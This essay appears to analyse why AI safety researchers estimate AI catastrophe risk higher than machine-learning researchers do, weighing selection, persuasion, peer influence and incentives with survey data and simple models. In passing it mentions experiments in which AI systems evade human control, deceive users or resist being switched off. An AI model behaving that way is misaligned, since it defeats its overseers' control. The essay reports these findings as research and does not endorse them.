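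The selection argument depends on whether the missing people would have given lower estimates. Some probably would have, including academic machine-learning researchers. But the pause campaigners and the people around the institute are among the most worried in the field, and leaving them out would lower the median. An invitation that favours agreement may therefore change the median little and mainly remove the highest and lowest estimates.

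The summit answers fit this idea. Their spread is about 1.35, compared with 1.7 under graded entry. Suppose the field had a median of 25% and a spread of 1.7, and the chance of an invitation followed a bell curve centered on 25%. To reduce the spread to 1.35, that curve would need a standard deviation of 2.2 in log-odds. A person at 3.5% or 75% would then be about 60% as likely to be invited as a person at 25%. This mild preference for the middle leaves the median unchanged, so the earlier filters would have to produce the entire gap. It doesn't fully explain the guests' answers, because it predicts that about five of the 59 would be below 5%, and none were.

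### How strong a preference to expect

If people chose their work by its importance, the simplest rule would be that their chance of entering the field is proportional to their estimate, because the estimate reflects how large they think the problem is. A person at 25% would then be five times as likely to enter as a person at 5%. Applied to the 2024 curve, this rule gives safety researchers a median of 38%, a gap of 1.72.

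A more careful person would ask how much their own work could reduce the risk. If they put the probability of catastrophe at p and expect their work to lower its log-odds by a small fixed amount, the expected fall in probability is proportional to p(1 − p), the slope of probability with respect to log-odds. The fall is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends, so someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible expects one career to make little difference. Someone at 25% expects a reduction about 3.9 times as large as someone at 5% does, since p(1 − p) is 0.1875 at 25% and 0.0475 at 5%.

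| Chance of entering proportional to | Advantage of 25% over 5% | Median of entrants, no noise | Median of entrants, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate, p | 5.0 times | 38% | 24% |
| The effect of one's work, p(1 − p) | 3.9 times | 26% | 20% |

The summit median of 25% lies within this range, and we did not adjust any number in either rule to fit it. The match is only weak evidence, because the two rules and two noise levels cover a wide span of medians, but it suggests that a twofold preference is plausible. If people responded to the stakes as they estimate them, the preference would be four- or fivefold, so a twofold preference would mean that they respond rather weakly.

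There are good reasons to expect entry to depend only weakly on a person's estimate. A person at 5% already has most of the reasons to enter the field, as does the person at 9% whom a 10% floor would exclude. Most people at either level also have mortgages, specialisms and colleagues they like, which discourage them from moving. And some join mainly because the research is interesting or a job came up, whatever their estimate.

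People inside the field have expected stronger sorting than they found. In 2017, after discussion with a researcher he trusted, Bensinger predicted that 80% of safety researchers would give catastrophe estimates above 10%. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* shows that even among technical researchers, only 10 of 15 did. He attributed part of the shortfall to changes in the field since 2017 and also doubted his original claim. The field has almost tripled since 2022, so it could now include even more people who would not have met his expectation.

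## Other causes that would produce the same gap

Selection alone could explain the gap if worried people were only about twice as likely as others to enter the field, but other causes may also contribute. AI safety researchers spend years reading the arguments for concern, work with colleagues who share that concern, and hold jobs whose importance depends on the danger being real. Any of these could raise a person's estimate after they join.

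### Telling the causes apart

If studying the arguments raises estimates, safety researchers must have had lower estimates before they began, and newcomers to the subject should change their estimates more than people who already know it. A random sample of machine-learning researchers should also give higher estimates after the same reading, even if they have no intention of joining the field. Selection predicts none of this, because in that account everyone arrives with the estimate they later report.

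If colleagues influence each other towards agreement, disagreement within a workplace should shrink over time, and people who change employers should move towards their new colleagues' views. Under graded entry, where the chance of joining rises smoothly with a person's estimate, entrants disagree as much as the pool they come from, and their disagreement does not shrink over time.

If pay, status and identity raise safety researchers' estimates, people who leave safety work should lower their estimates afterwards, and safety researchers should give higher estimates under their own names than anonymously. Selection would also lead people with low estimates to leave, but their estimates would fall before they left.

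Most of the published evidence concerns study. There is much less on colleagues, and almost none on pay and status.

### Familiarity and worry

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looks most closely at whether AI experts know the arguments. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk.

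The answers fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The tool camp was less familiar with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.)

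Respondents who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. This accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers, and the safety researchers alone may have produced much of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of respondents, but it seems that only seven of them rated the statements, because their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

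The published percentages fit 7 people out of 86. If those seven rated their familiarity two points above everyone else on Field's scale of 0 to 4, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. Most of the result would then reflect safety researchers' knowledge of their own field's vocabulary.

Even a strong correlation between familiarity with safety research and worry about catastrophe would not show which came first. Reading about instrumental convergence may make researchers worry, but those who already worry are also more likely to look it up. A taste for abstract argument could lead to both the reading and the worry. Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research may be right, but a survey taken once cannot show whether respondents read the research before or after they began to worry.

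Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated selection from the effect of reading about AI risk. Before rating the statements a second time, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The 87 people who reached this stage were split into groups of about 22, too few to detect a change of a few tenths of a point. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on the statement about overstated risks, so we can conclude only that a few minutes' reading does not close most of that gap.

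### What happens when people hear the arguments

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 heard them for about an hour. Kestin and Soares report that its mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and its median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose by 0.26 in log-odds, about a quarter of the gap between the professions.

Estimates rose most among newcomers, as the study explanation predicts. The average rise was 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the subject before, 10 among those with moderate exposure, and 3 among those with a great deal. Estimates fell by 4 points among self-described experts. A rise of 12 points from about 50% is an increase of 0.49 in log-odds.

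Another result fits badly with the explanation that reading about AI risk raises estimates. Before the event, people who had read a lot about the subject did not give significantly different estimates from people who had read little. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who knows little about AI risk probably comes to such a talk only if the idea already worries them, while someone who knows a lot may come out of professional interest. This selection could hide an effect of reading that exists among people in general.

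The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of answering just after a persuasive speaker. It also didn't survey the audience again a month later.

In September 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young published a larger and more sober test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated again. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

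In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose from 24% by about 1.3 percentage points, or 0.07 in log-odds. Sixteen increases of that size would equal the gap. Safety researchers encounter far more than sixteen arguments, but an argument presumably persuades less when it overlaps with earlier ones.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the others, but readers rated it among the most compelling, which suggests that many people were not responding to the content. Grace and Young call the poll small and scrappy, and they found that the answer format (a slider, buttons or free text) greatly affected how often people changed their estimates.

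The most useful result was unplanned. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. In the rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This supports Sempere's point about one-sided reading, since what a newcomer learns from a year of study may depend on whether the reading list includes counterarguments.

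Neither experiment involved machine-learning researchers. In early 2022, Vael Gates held 97 interviews with such researchers that covered the main arguments for AI risk. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A companion analysis, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates recontacted replied, so the 51% does not come from only a few enthusiasts. It also found that people who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, and that newcomers were perhaps more likely to change their beliefs lastingly.

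A lasting effect on beliefs could be a large change in a catastrophe estimate or a new interest in a topic, and it could go in either direction. It is still the best sign that hearing the arguments has a lasting effect on the profession from which the selection models draw their entrants. Of the researchers interviewed, 15% said they had done something new at work because of the interview. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Evidently, a conversation can change someone's mind without recruiting them.

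### Eight weeks of debate

The longest test of deliberate persuasion is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The eleven in the concerned group were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The sceptical group had nine generalists with outstanding forecasting records and two specialists.

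The participants read, argued on a private forum and held moderated video calls for eight weeks. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than the survey questions because it excludes most kinds of disempowerment.

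| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups narrowed from 5.81 to 5.34 in log-odds over eight weeks, a reduction of about 8%. The debate accounts for less than that, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

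Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason, since at the end each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for the others.

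Eighty hours on the subject, more than most machine-learning researchers will ever spend, moved the median sceptic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 830. This is a problem for the idea that anyone who studies the arguments will come to share the safety researchers' estimates. However, the organisers had chosen sceptics whom the arguments had already failed to persuade, since they still put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% after an earlier tournament on the same questions. The Harvard audience came from the other extreme. A typical future safety researcher, perhaps a student who puts the risk at 10% without having thought much about it, resembles neither group.

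Committed specialists also often change their views only slightly when they debate each other, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated.

AI safety researchers who trust long theoretical arguments probably did so before they joined the field. If so, that trust could have drawn them to the field and also made them more responsive to what they read there. Selection would then favour people who are easy to persuade, whatever their estimate when they joined.

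### Colleagues

The same project produced one of the few findings on peer influence. Participants looked for near-term events that would change their minds, and one of the most informative for each group was whether their own peers had changed theirs by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests that they have learned something. However, the researchers could not rule out conformity.

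*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the earlier tournament, the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of it would be. Someone surrounded by worried colleagues could easily make this mistake, and it could keep their own estimate high, because agreeing with a majority they imagine feels safe. But people also overestimate how many others share their views when nobody has influenced them.

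*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey of 91 readers of two online forums where AI risk is a frequent topic. Asked whom they deferred to on when advanced AI would arrive, respondents most often named themselves. This is only slight evidence against peer influence, because people can misjudge who has influenced them and the question was about timing rather than danger.

Mutual influence cannot create a gap by itself. If every member of a group moves a fifth of the way towards the group's median, the spread shrinks by a fifth and the median does not change. That would reduce the pool's spread from 1.7 to 1.36, almost exactly the 1.35 of the summit answers, although selective invitations or less noisy answers could also explain the narrower spread.

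Conformity raises the median only if people move towards colleagues more worried than they are. Suppose recruits arrive with a median of 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, and each moves a fifth of the way towards prominent colleagues at 50%, or 0. The new median is 0.8 × (−1.39) = −1.11, which is 25%. In this example, conformity contributes 0.28 log-odds to the gap and selection the other 0.81. Conformity this mild is compatible with the wide range of the summit answers, but strong conformity is not, because it would leave people with less to disagree about.

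### Pay, status and identity

In an online discussion of the forecasting results, one commenter claimed that AI safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to exaggerate the dangers. Others replied that people who wanted to be rich and famous would be unlikely to choose AI safety, and that people in the field have skills other employers want. Both replies weaken the argument about money more than the one about status. Someone who could easily find another job can still find it painful to conclude that they spent ten years working on a remote danger.

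Incentives would widen the gap if they pushed safety researchers' estimates up and machine-learning researchers' estimates down. One objection to this explanation is that it is too easy to reverse, because AI developers have strong reasons to play the risk down. That is a good reason not to use incentives to decide which group is right, but it does not count against incentives as a cause of the gap.

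The direct evidence is slight. Karger and colleagues found that the strong proponents of AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. They suggest that people search more freely for confirming evidence when they won't be embarrassed by a result that proves them wrong. Identity could work in the same way, since people risk little by holding a view that won't be tested for decades. But selection would also produce this pattern, because a field that recruits people for their views on long-run catastrophe will contain unusual long-run views and fairly ordinary short-run ones.

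The concerned group's behaviour in the eight-week debate counts somewhat against a strong effect, because people who were mainly defending a side would have had little reason to concede so much. Six of its eleven members lowered their estimates and none raised them, although their side's position was on display. The two sides also gave similar answers when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

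### Adding the causes together

In log-odds these contributions add. Under graded entry selection supplies bs², where b measures how strongly the estimate affects entry and s is the spread of the pool. If joining the field then raises everyone's estimate by c on average, the gap is

gap = bs² + c

Here c covers study, colleagues and incentives together. It also includes any downward pressure within machine learning that a person escapes by leaving.

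Suppose studying the subject adds 0.5 and the other causes add nothing. Selection must then account for the remaining 0.60, so b is 0.60/2.89, or 0.21. A person at 25% then needs to be only about 1.5 times as likely to enter the field as a person at 5%.

An increase of 0.5 would raise a 10% estimate to between 15% and 16%. The Harvard newcomers moved about that far in an hour, and it is about seven times the average effect of a single argument in the AI Impacts poll. Nobody has measured how much years in the field change someone's estimate, so the table gives a range. The last column assumes that half of the variance in the pool's answers is response noise.

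| Average change after entry (c) | Left for selection | Advantage of 25% over 5%, no noise | Advantage with reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.35 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.10 | 0 | none | none |

Other causes most reduce the need for selection when the survey answers are noisy. With a reliability of 0.5, a contribution of 0.5 from study halves the advantage that selection needs. A reader who finds a fourfold preference hard to believe can therefore still treat selection as the larger cause by assuming a modest amount of persuasion.

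The table includes the first row because familiarity can also make people less worried. The few experts at Harvard who changed their answers lowered their estimates, as did the concerned forecasters. If working in the field usually makes people slightly less worried, selection has to be stronger than the gap suggests.

### Why one survey cannot divide the gap

The equation has one known quantity, the gap, and two unknowns, b and c. Surveying more safety researchers would not help separate them, because the two causes can produce identical answers. A change of c in everyone who joins shifts their whole bell curve up without changing its spread, just as graded entry does. Safety researchers have the same median, the same quartiles and the same share of people below 5% whether b is 0.38 and c is 0, or b is 0 and c is 1.10.

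Their estimates from before they joined could:

| History | Median before entry | Median now |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 25% | 25% |
| Selection supplies 0.60, study 0.50 | 17% | 25% |
| Change after entry only | 10% | 25% |

Nobody appears to have published estimates recorded before people entered AI safety, though collecting them would not be very hard. With a spread of 1.7 in log-odds, the median of about 110 people has a standard error of 0.2, and the three starting medians lie 0.5 to 0.6 apart. Following a random sample of machine-learning researchers would be slow, because at an entry rate of 1% it would take 11,000 of them to yield 110 safety researchers. Following research fellows would be much quicker. If 80% go on to work in the field, as MATS reports, 140 fellows would be enough, and the organisers could ask for an estimate on the application form and promise not to use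 it in selection.

Fellows have already done much of their reading, though, so the answer depends on when we count entry as beginning. A student might put the risk at 5% before joining a university safety group, 20% when applying for a first job two years later, and 25% after some time in that job. The change in log-odds after entry is 0.29 if entry begins with the job application, but 1.85 if it begins with joining the group. People may therefore agree on every fact about this student and still disagree about whether to call the case selection or persuasion.

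Selection and persuasion can also interact so that the gap can't sensibly be divided between them. Suppose 100 students all start with an estimate of 10%, and a course raises 20 of them to 30%. Twelve of those 20 take up safety work, as do eight of the other 80, so the recruits' median estimate is 30%. Without the course, it would be 10%. It would also be 10% if the recruits were a random 20 of the students, since only about four of them would be at 30%. Removing either cause would therefore remove the whole gap.

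Asking established safety researchers to recall their old estimates is a poor substitute for collecting estimates when they enter the field, because people tend to remember having believed something close to what they believe now. Comparing recent recruits with veterans can also mislead. If recruits with low estimates leave, the median among those who stay rises even though nobody has changed their mind, and the work will seem to have made the veterans more worried. A study that collects estimates at entry would therefore have to keep surveying the people who quit.

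## Selection among machine-learning researchers, and which estimate to trust

Machine-learning researchers also chose their field, and the ones in the survey chose to answer it. Either choice could have raised or lowered their median of 10%, which stands in the models so far for what people think before any selection.

### Who answered the survey

For the December 2024 wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 wave had a response rate of 15%.

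The formula for entry rates also applies to survey replies. The shift in the median is ρ × s × φ(z)/r, where ρ is now the correlation between a person's catastrophe estimate and their propensity to reply. At a response rate of 10%, φ(z)/r is 1.755. With a spread of 1.7, a correlation of 0.1 raises the respondents' median by 0.1 × 1.7 × 1.755 = 0.30. The median of everyone invited would then have log-odds of −2.20 − 0.30 = −2.50, which is 7.6%. If worried people were less likely to reply, a correlation of −0.1 would put it at 13%.

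| Correlation between estimate and replying | Reply rate of people at 10% or more, relative to people below 10% | Median of everyone invited | Gap with the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 3.0 times | 3.5% | 2.23 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 times | 5% | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 7.6% | 1.40 |
| 0 | equal | 10% | 1.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.76 times | 13% | 0.80 |
| −0.25 | 0.49 times | 19% | 0.35 |

A weak correlation between people's risk estimates and their likelihood of replying therefore matters, but only a strong one would change the median drastically. For the true median to be 3.5%, people who put the risk at 10% or more would have to reply three times as often as everyone else.

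AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that a selection effect this large is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 15% of the people who opened the questions left without answering any. Those who left had seen at most three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. If the same share left in 2024, and all of them had lower estimates than anyone who stayed, the median of everyone who opened the survey would be at the respondents' 41st percentile ((0.50 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.41). That corresponds to an estimate of 7% on the 2024 curve. This is the worst case for people who opened the survey, but it leaves out the much larger number who never did.

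AI Impacts also compared response rates and answers across the groups it could identify. In 2023, women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher catastrophe estimates, so a survey with equal response rates would have found slightly more concern. The organisers had worried that people would recognise their connection with AI safety, so in 2022 they sent invitations under several combinations of names and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They saw no systematic difference in replies.

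AI Impacts' best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce its survey's median comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of worry about it. This result doesn't help with the opposite problem, that researchers who think the subject silly may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024, it gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why, but only 12 used it. Two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

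Critics see the low response rate as a more basic flaw. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' post on the 2023 wave, pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. She thought unconcerned researchers were less likely to have opened the survey, and suggested inviting fewer people and paying each more. AI Impacts replied that it had tried paying $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate had fallen.

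The formula supports part of the commenter's case. A response rate of 60% would lower φ(z)/r from 1.755 to 0.64, which would remove almost two-thirds of the bias. A correlation of 0.1 would then imply a true median of 9.1% instead of 7.6%. But a low response rate only magnifies an existing correlation, and the dispute is about how large that correlation is.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered whether concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply, and thought that implausibly large for a survey about progress in AI. Even a factor of two would have surprised him. The largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 times. If concerned researchers were more or less likely to reply by a factor of 1.5, the median of everyone invited in 2024 would be about 7% or 15% respectively, and the gap with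 the summit 1.53 or 0.67. This uncertainty is about as large as that from the summit's small sample alone.

Social scientists have a different objection. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the diversity of their views. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, which contained the open question about researchers' worries, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. But of the 99,516 authors they emailed, only 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 responses entered the analysis. They offered no payment, so people with something to say about AI may have been more likely to take part. Their response rate was even lower than the other survey's,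 so their results can't correct for its non-response. Most people invited to either survey didn't respond, and nobody knows what they think.

According to Portfolio, the organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less at the six venues, which made their staff less likely to be invited. Including them could raise or lower the median. Several have given high estimates in public, but most of those work on safety. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes 12 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The interviewers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, acknowledge that they recruited through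 their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are among the engineers who train the models.

### Who becomes a machine-learning researcher

People who fear AI have a reason to stay out of the field that builds it, and some already in the field leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that the companies could not fully control what they were building. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Others stay because they are worried. Nanda told his interviewers that he would leave if he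 didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks.

Such departures can barely move the profession's median estimate. If the most worried 2% of machine-learning researchers left, the median would fall from 10% to 9.6%. Selection at the start of a career could have a much larger effect, because only a small share of the people who could have become machine-learning researchers did. As one commenter on the 2023 results put it, being an AI researcher selects for thinking AI is promising.

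In the graded model, selection into machine learning could lower the median estimate from 25% to 10%. Suppose the pool is now everyone who might have entered either field, with a spread of 1.7 in log-odds, and a person at 25% is half as likely to go into machine learning as a person at 5%. The odds at 25% are 6.33 times those at 5%, so 6.33^b = 0.5 and b = −0.375. Graded entry shifts the median by bs², or −0.375 × 2.89 = −1.08. If the median after this shift is −2.20 (10%), the median before it was −2.20 + 1.08 = −1.12, or 25%.

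Safety researchers could be a random sample of the pool, with the whole gap coming from hopeful people choosing machine learning. The pool's median would then equal the safety leaders' median, which is −1.10 in log-odds, or 25%. If selection is equally strong in both fields, the pool's median lies halfway between −1.10 and the machine-learning researchers' −2.20, at −1.65, or 16%.

| Where selection happens | Chance of joining safety research, 25% relative to 5% | Chance of joining machine learning, 25% relative to 5% | Median of the pool |
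|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 2.0 times | equal | 10% |
| Both fields equally | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 16% |
| Machine learning only | equal | 0.5 times | 25% |

All three rows give 10% for machine-learning researchers and 25% for safety researchers, so the two surveys cannot tell us which row is right.

There are reasons to doubt the last row. Many machine-learning researchers chose their field before AI catastrophe was a common topic, and few can have compared a 5% risk with a 25% risk when they applied for a doctorate. Selection would have had to act through a related trait, such as general optimism about technology. Another influence probably works in the opposite direction, because a student who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason both to study it and to think it could end badly than one who expects progress to stall.

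The general public's estimates are a rough check. Among Americans polled by AI Impacts in 2024, the median before they read any arguments was 11%, very close to the machine-learning researchers' 10%. The public's mean was 24%, compared with the researchers' 18.3%. If most people started at 25% and only the hopeful went into machine learning, the public's median should have been much higher than 11%. But the people who might have become machine-learning researchers are mostly students with a talent for mathematics, so a poll of ordinary Americans is weak evidence about them. Selection has probably lowered the machine-learning median somewhat, but 25% is probably too high for the pool of potential researchers.

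### Discounting the safety researchers

People often argue that selection causes the gap, so the safety researchers' higher estimate is an artefact and we should use the machine-learning researchers' estimate instead. This argument holds only if three claims are true.

The argument assumes that selection caused the gap. Fairly mild selection could have produced it, but the surveys cannot rule out that researchers were persuaded after entering the field. The argument weakens gradually as other causes account for more of the gap. If selection produced half of the gap, removing its effect would lower the safety leaders' median from 25% to 16%, rather than to the 10% expected if selection produced all of it.

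It also requires selection to have picked out people who were mistaken. Suppose there are two worlds, each with 1,000 people who could go into either field. In both worlds, 300 people put the risk at 25% and 700 put it at 10%. One in 20 of the first group and one in 100 of the second go into safety research, and everyone else goes into machine learning. Nobody changes their mind.

| | Safety researchers | Machine-learning researchers |
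|---|---|---|
| People at 25% | 15 | 285 |
| People at 10% | 7 | 693 |
| Median | 25% | 10% |

In the first world, the 300 have read and correctly understood experiments in which AI systems evade human control, while the 700 have never looked at them. Someone with all the evidence would put the risk at 25%. In the second world, the 300 have accepted a bad argument that the 700 have correctly rejected, and someone with all the evidence would put the risk at 10%. Selection explains the entire gap in both worlds, and a survey would give identical results in both. Discounting the safety researchers' estimates gives the right answer only in the second world.

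Showing that selection occurred therefore doesn't explain why the 300 differed from the 700 to begin with. The worried people in a real pool probably include some who know more, some who reason badly, and some who are gloomy by temperament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. This suggests that missing information isn't the only reason people in the pool disagree, which counts against the simplest version of the first world. It doesn't support the second world, because people with the same data can also differ in how well they interpret it.

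Finally, the argument works only if machine-learning researchers are a neutral group. If hopeful people tend to go into machine learning, the same reasoning would imply that their 10% median is too low. Applying the argument to both groups would give an estimate between the two medians, at 16% if selection were equally strong in both.

Even a reader who finds each claim likely has reason to doubt the conclusion. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In the other 66% of cases, the safety researchers could still be wrong, but selection wouldn't justify ignoring them.

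Someone who has to use a single number and has no view on which field selects more strongly can defend 16% more easily than 10% or 25%, because it is the median we would expect from people before they choose a field. But it only summarizes the opinions of a hypothetical group, and in the first of the two worlds above, most of that group is wrong.

### Does longer study settle it?

Defenders of the higher estimate can reply that we usually trust the people who have studied a subject longest. Safety researchers have spent years on the question, while only about a tenth of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 described it as a particular interest. Christiano's impression is that the machine-learning researchers who have thought hardest about AI risk are, if anything, slightly more worried than the survey respondents.

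People who keep studying a question are not a random sample of those who started. Suppose 100 students all put the risk at 10% and spend a year reading about it. Thirty find the case for concern convincing and raise their estimates to 24%, while the other 70 find it weak and lower theirs to 4%. The average is still 10% (0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 4), so the group as a whole is no more worried than before. Half of the 30 then take jobs in AI safety, but only seven of the 70 do. Ten years later, those 22 people know far more about the subject than anyone else from the class, and their median estimate is 24%.

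A survey of the most experienced people would suggest that studying the arguments leads to an estimate of 24%, although it led most of the class to 4%. The survey would leave out the 63 students who studied the arguments, found them weak and moved on to other jobs. Those jobs also keep them from writing papers about what was wrong with the arguments.

Selection affects every field to some extent. People who believe in homeopathy are more likely to become homeopaths, and people who find earthquakes interesting are more likely to become seismologists. We trust seismologists because earthquakes keep happening, so their models can be checked against measurements. That feedback can correct a field that began with a biased set of recruits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, in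 a discussion of when advanced AI will arrive. The problem is worse for forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody could check them after an extinction.

Safety researchers do get feedback on narrower matters, such as whether AI systems deceive their users in tests or resist being switched off. Their knowledge of current systems is therefore much better grounded than their catastrophe estimates, which also depend on what future systems will be like and how governments and companies will respond. Their years of study give us good reason to consider their arguments, but less reason to adopt their estimates.

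A neutral test would avoid self-selection. A research team could pick machine-learning researchers at random, pay them to study the question for several months with material from both sides, and record their estimates before and after. The payment would have to be large enough for uninterested researchers to accept. If most of the group moved towards 25%, the argument from longer study would become much stronger.

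### Forecasters and panels outside both fields

Another way to avoid both kinds of selection is to ask people who belong to neither group. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, included AI specialists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on questions whose answers are now known. Both estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 and, separately, that it would cause human extinction by 2100.

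More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute put the first of these questions to a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the experts answered for two scenarios of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

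| Median estimate, by 2100 | AI kills more than 10% of people | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% | not reported |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | not reported |

Only the tournament's AI experts go above 10%, and no group comes near 25%. These figures seem to favour the machine-learning researchers, but the questions behind them leave out much of what the surveys count as a catastrophe. AI Impacts and the summit organisers both included permanent disempowerment, in which people might lose control of their future without dying in large numbers, while the tournament and the panel counted only deaths. However, the panel would count an AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people, whereas the surveys would not if humanity recovered.

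The effect of leaving out disempowerment could be large. Suppose that half of the catastrophes survey respondents have in mind would kill more than 10% of humanity. The machine-learning median of 10% would then correspond to 5% on the panel's question, and the summit median of 25% to 12.5%, slightly above the panel's figure for rapid progress. If only a quarter would, the figures would be 2.5% and about 6%, both between the panel's answers for slow and rapid progress. We don't know the fraction, so we can't use the panel to choose between the two medians.

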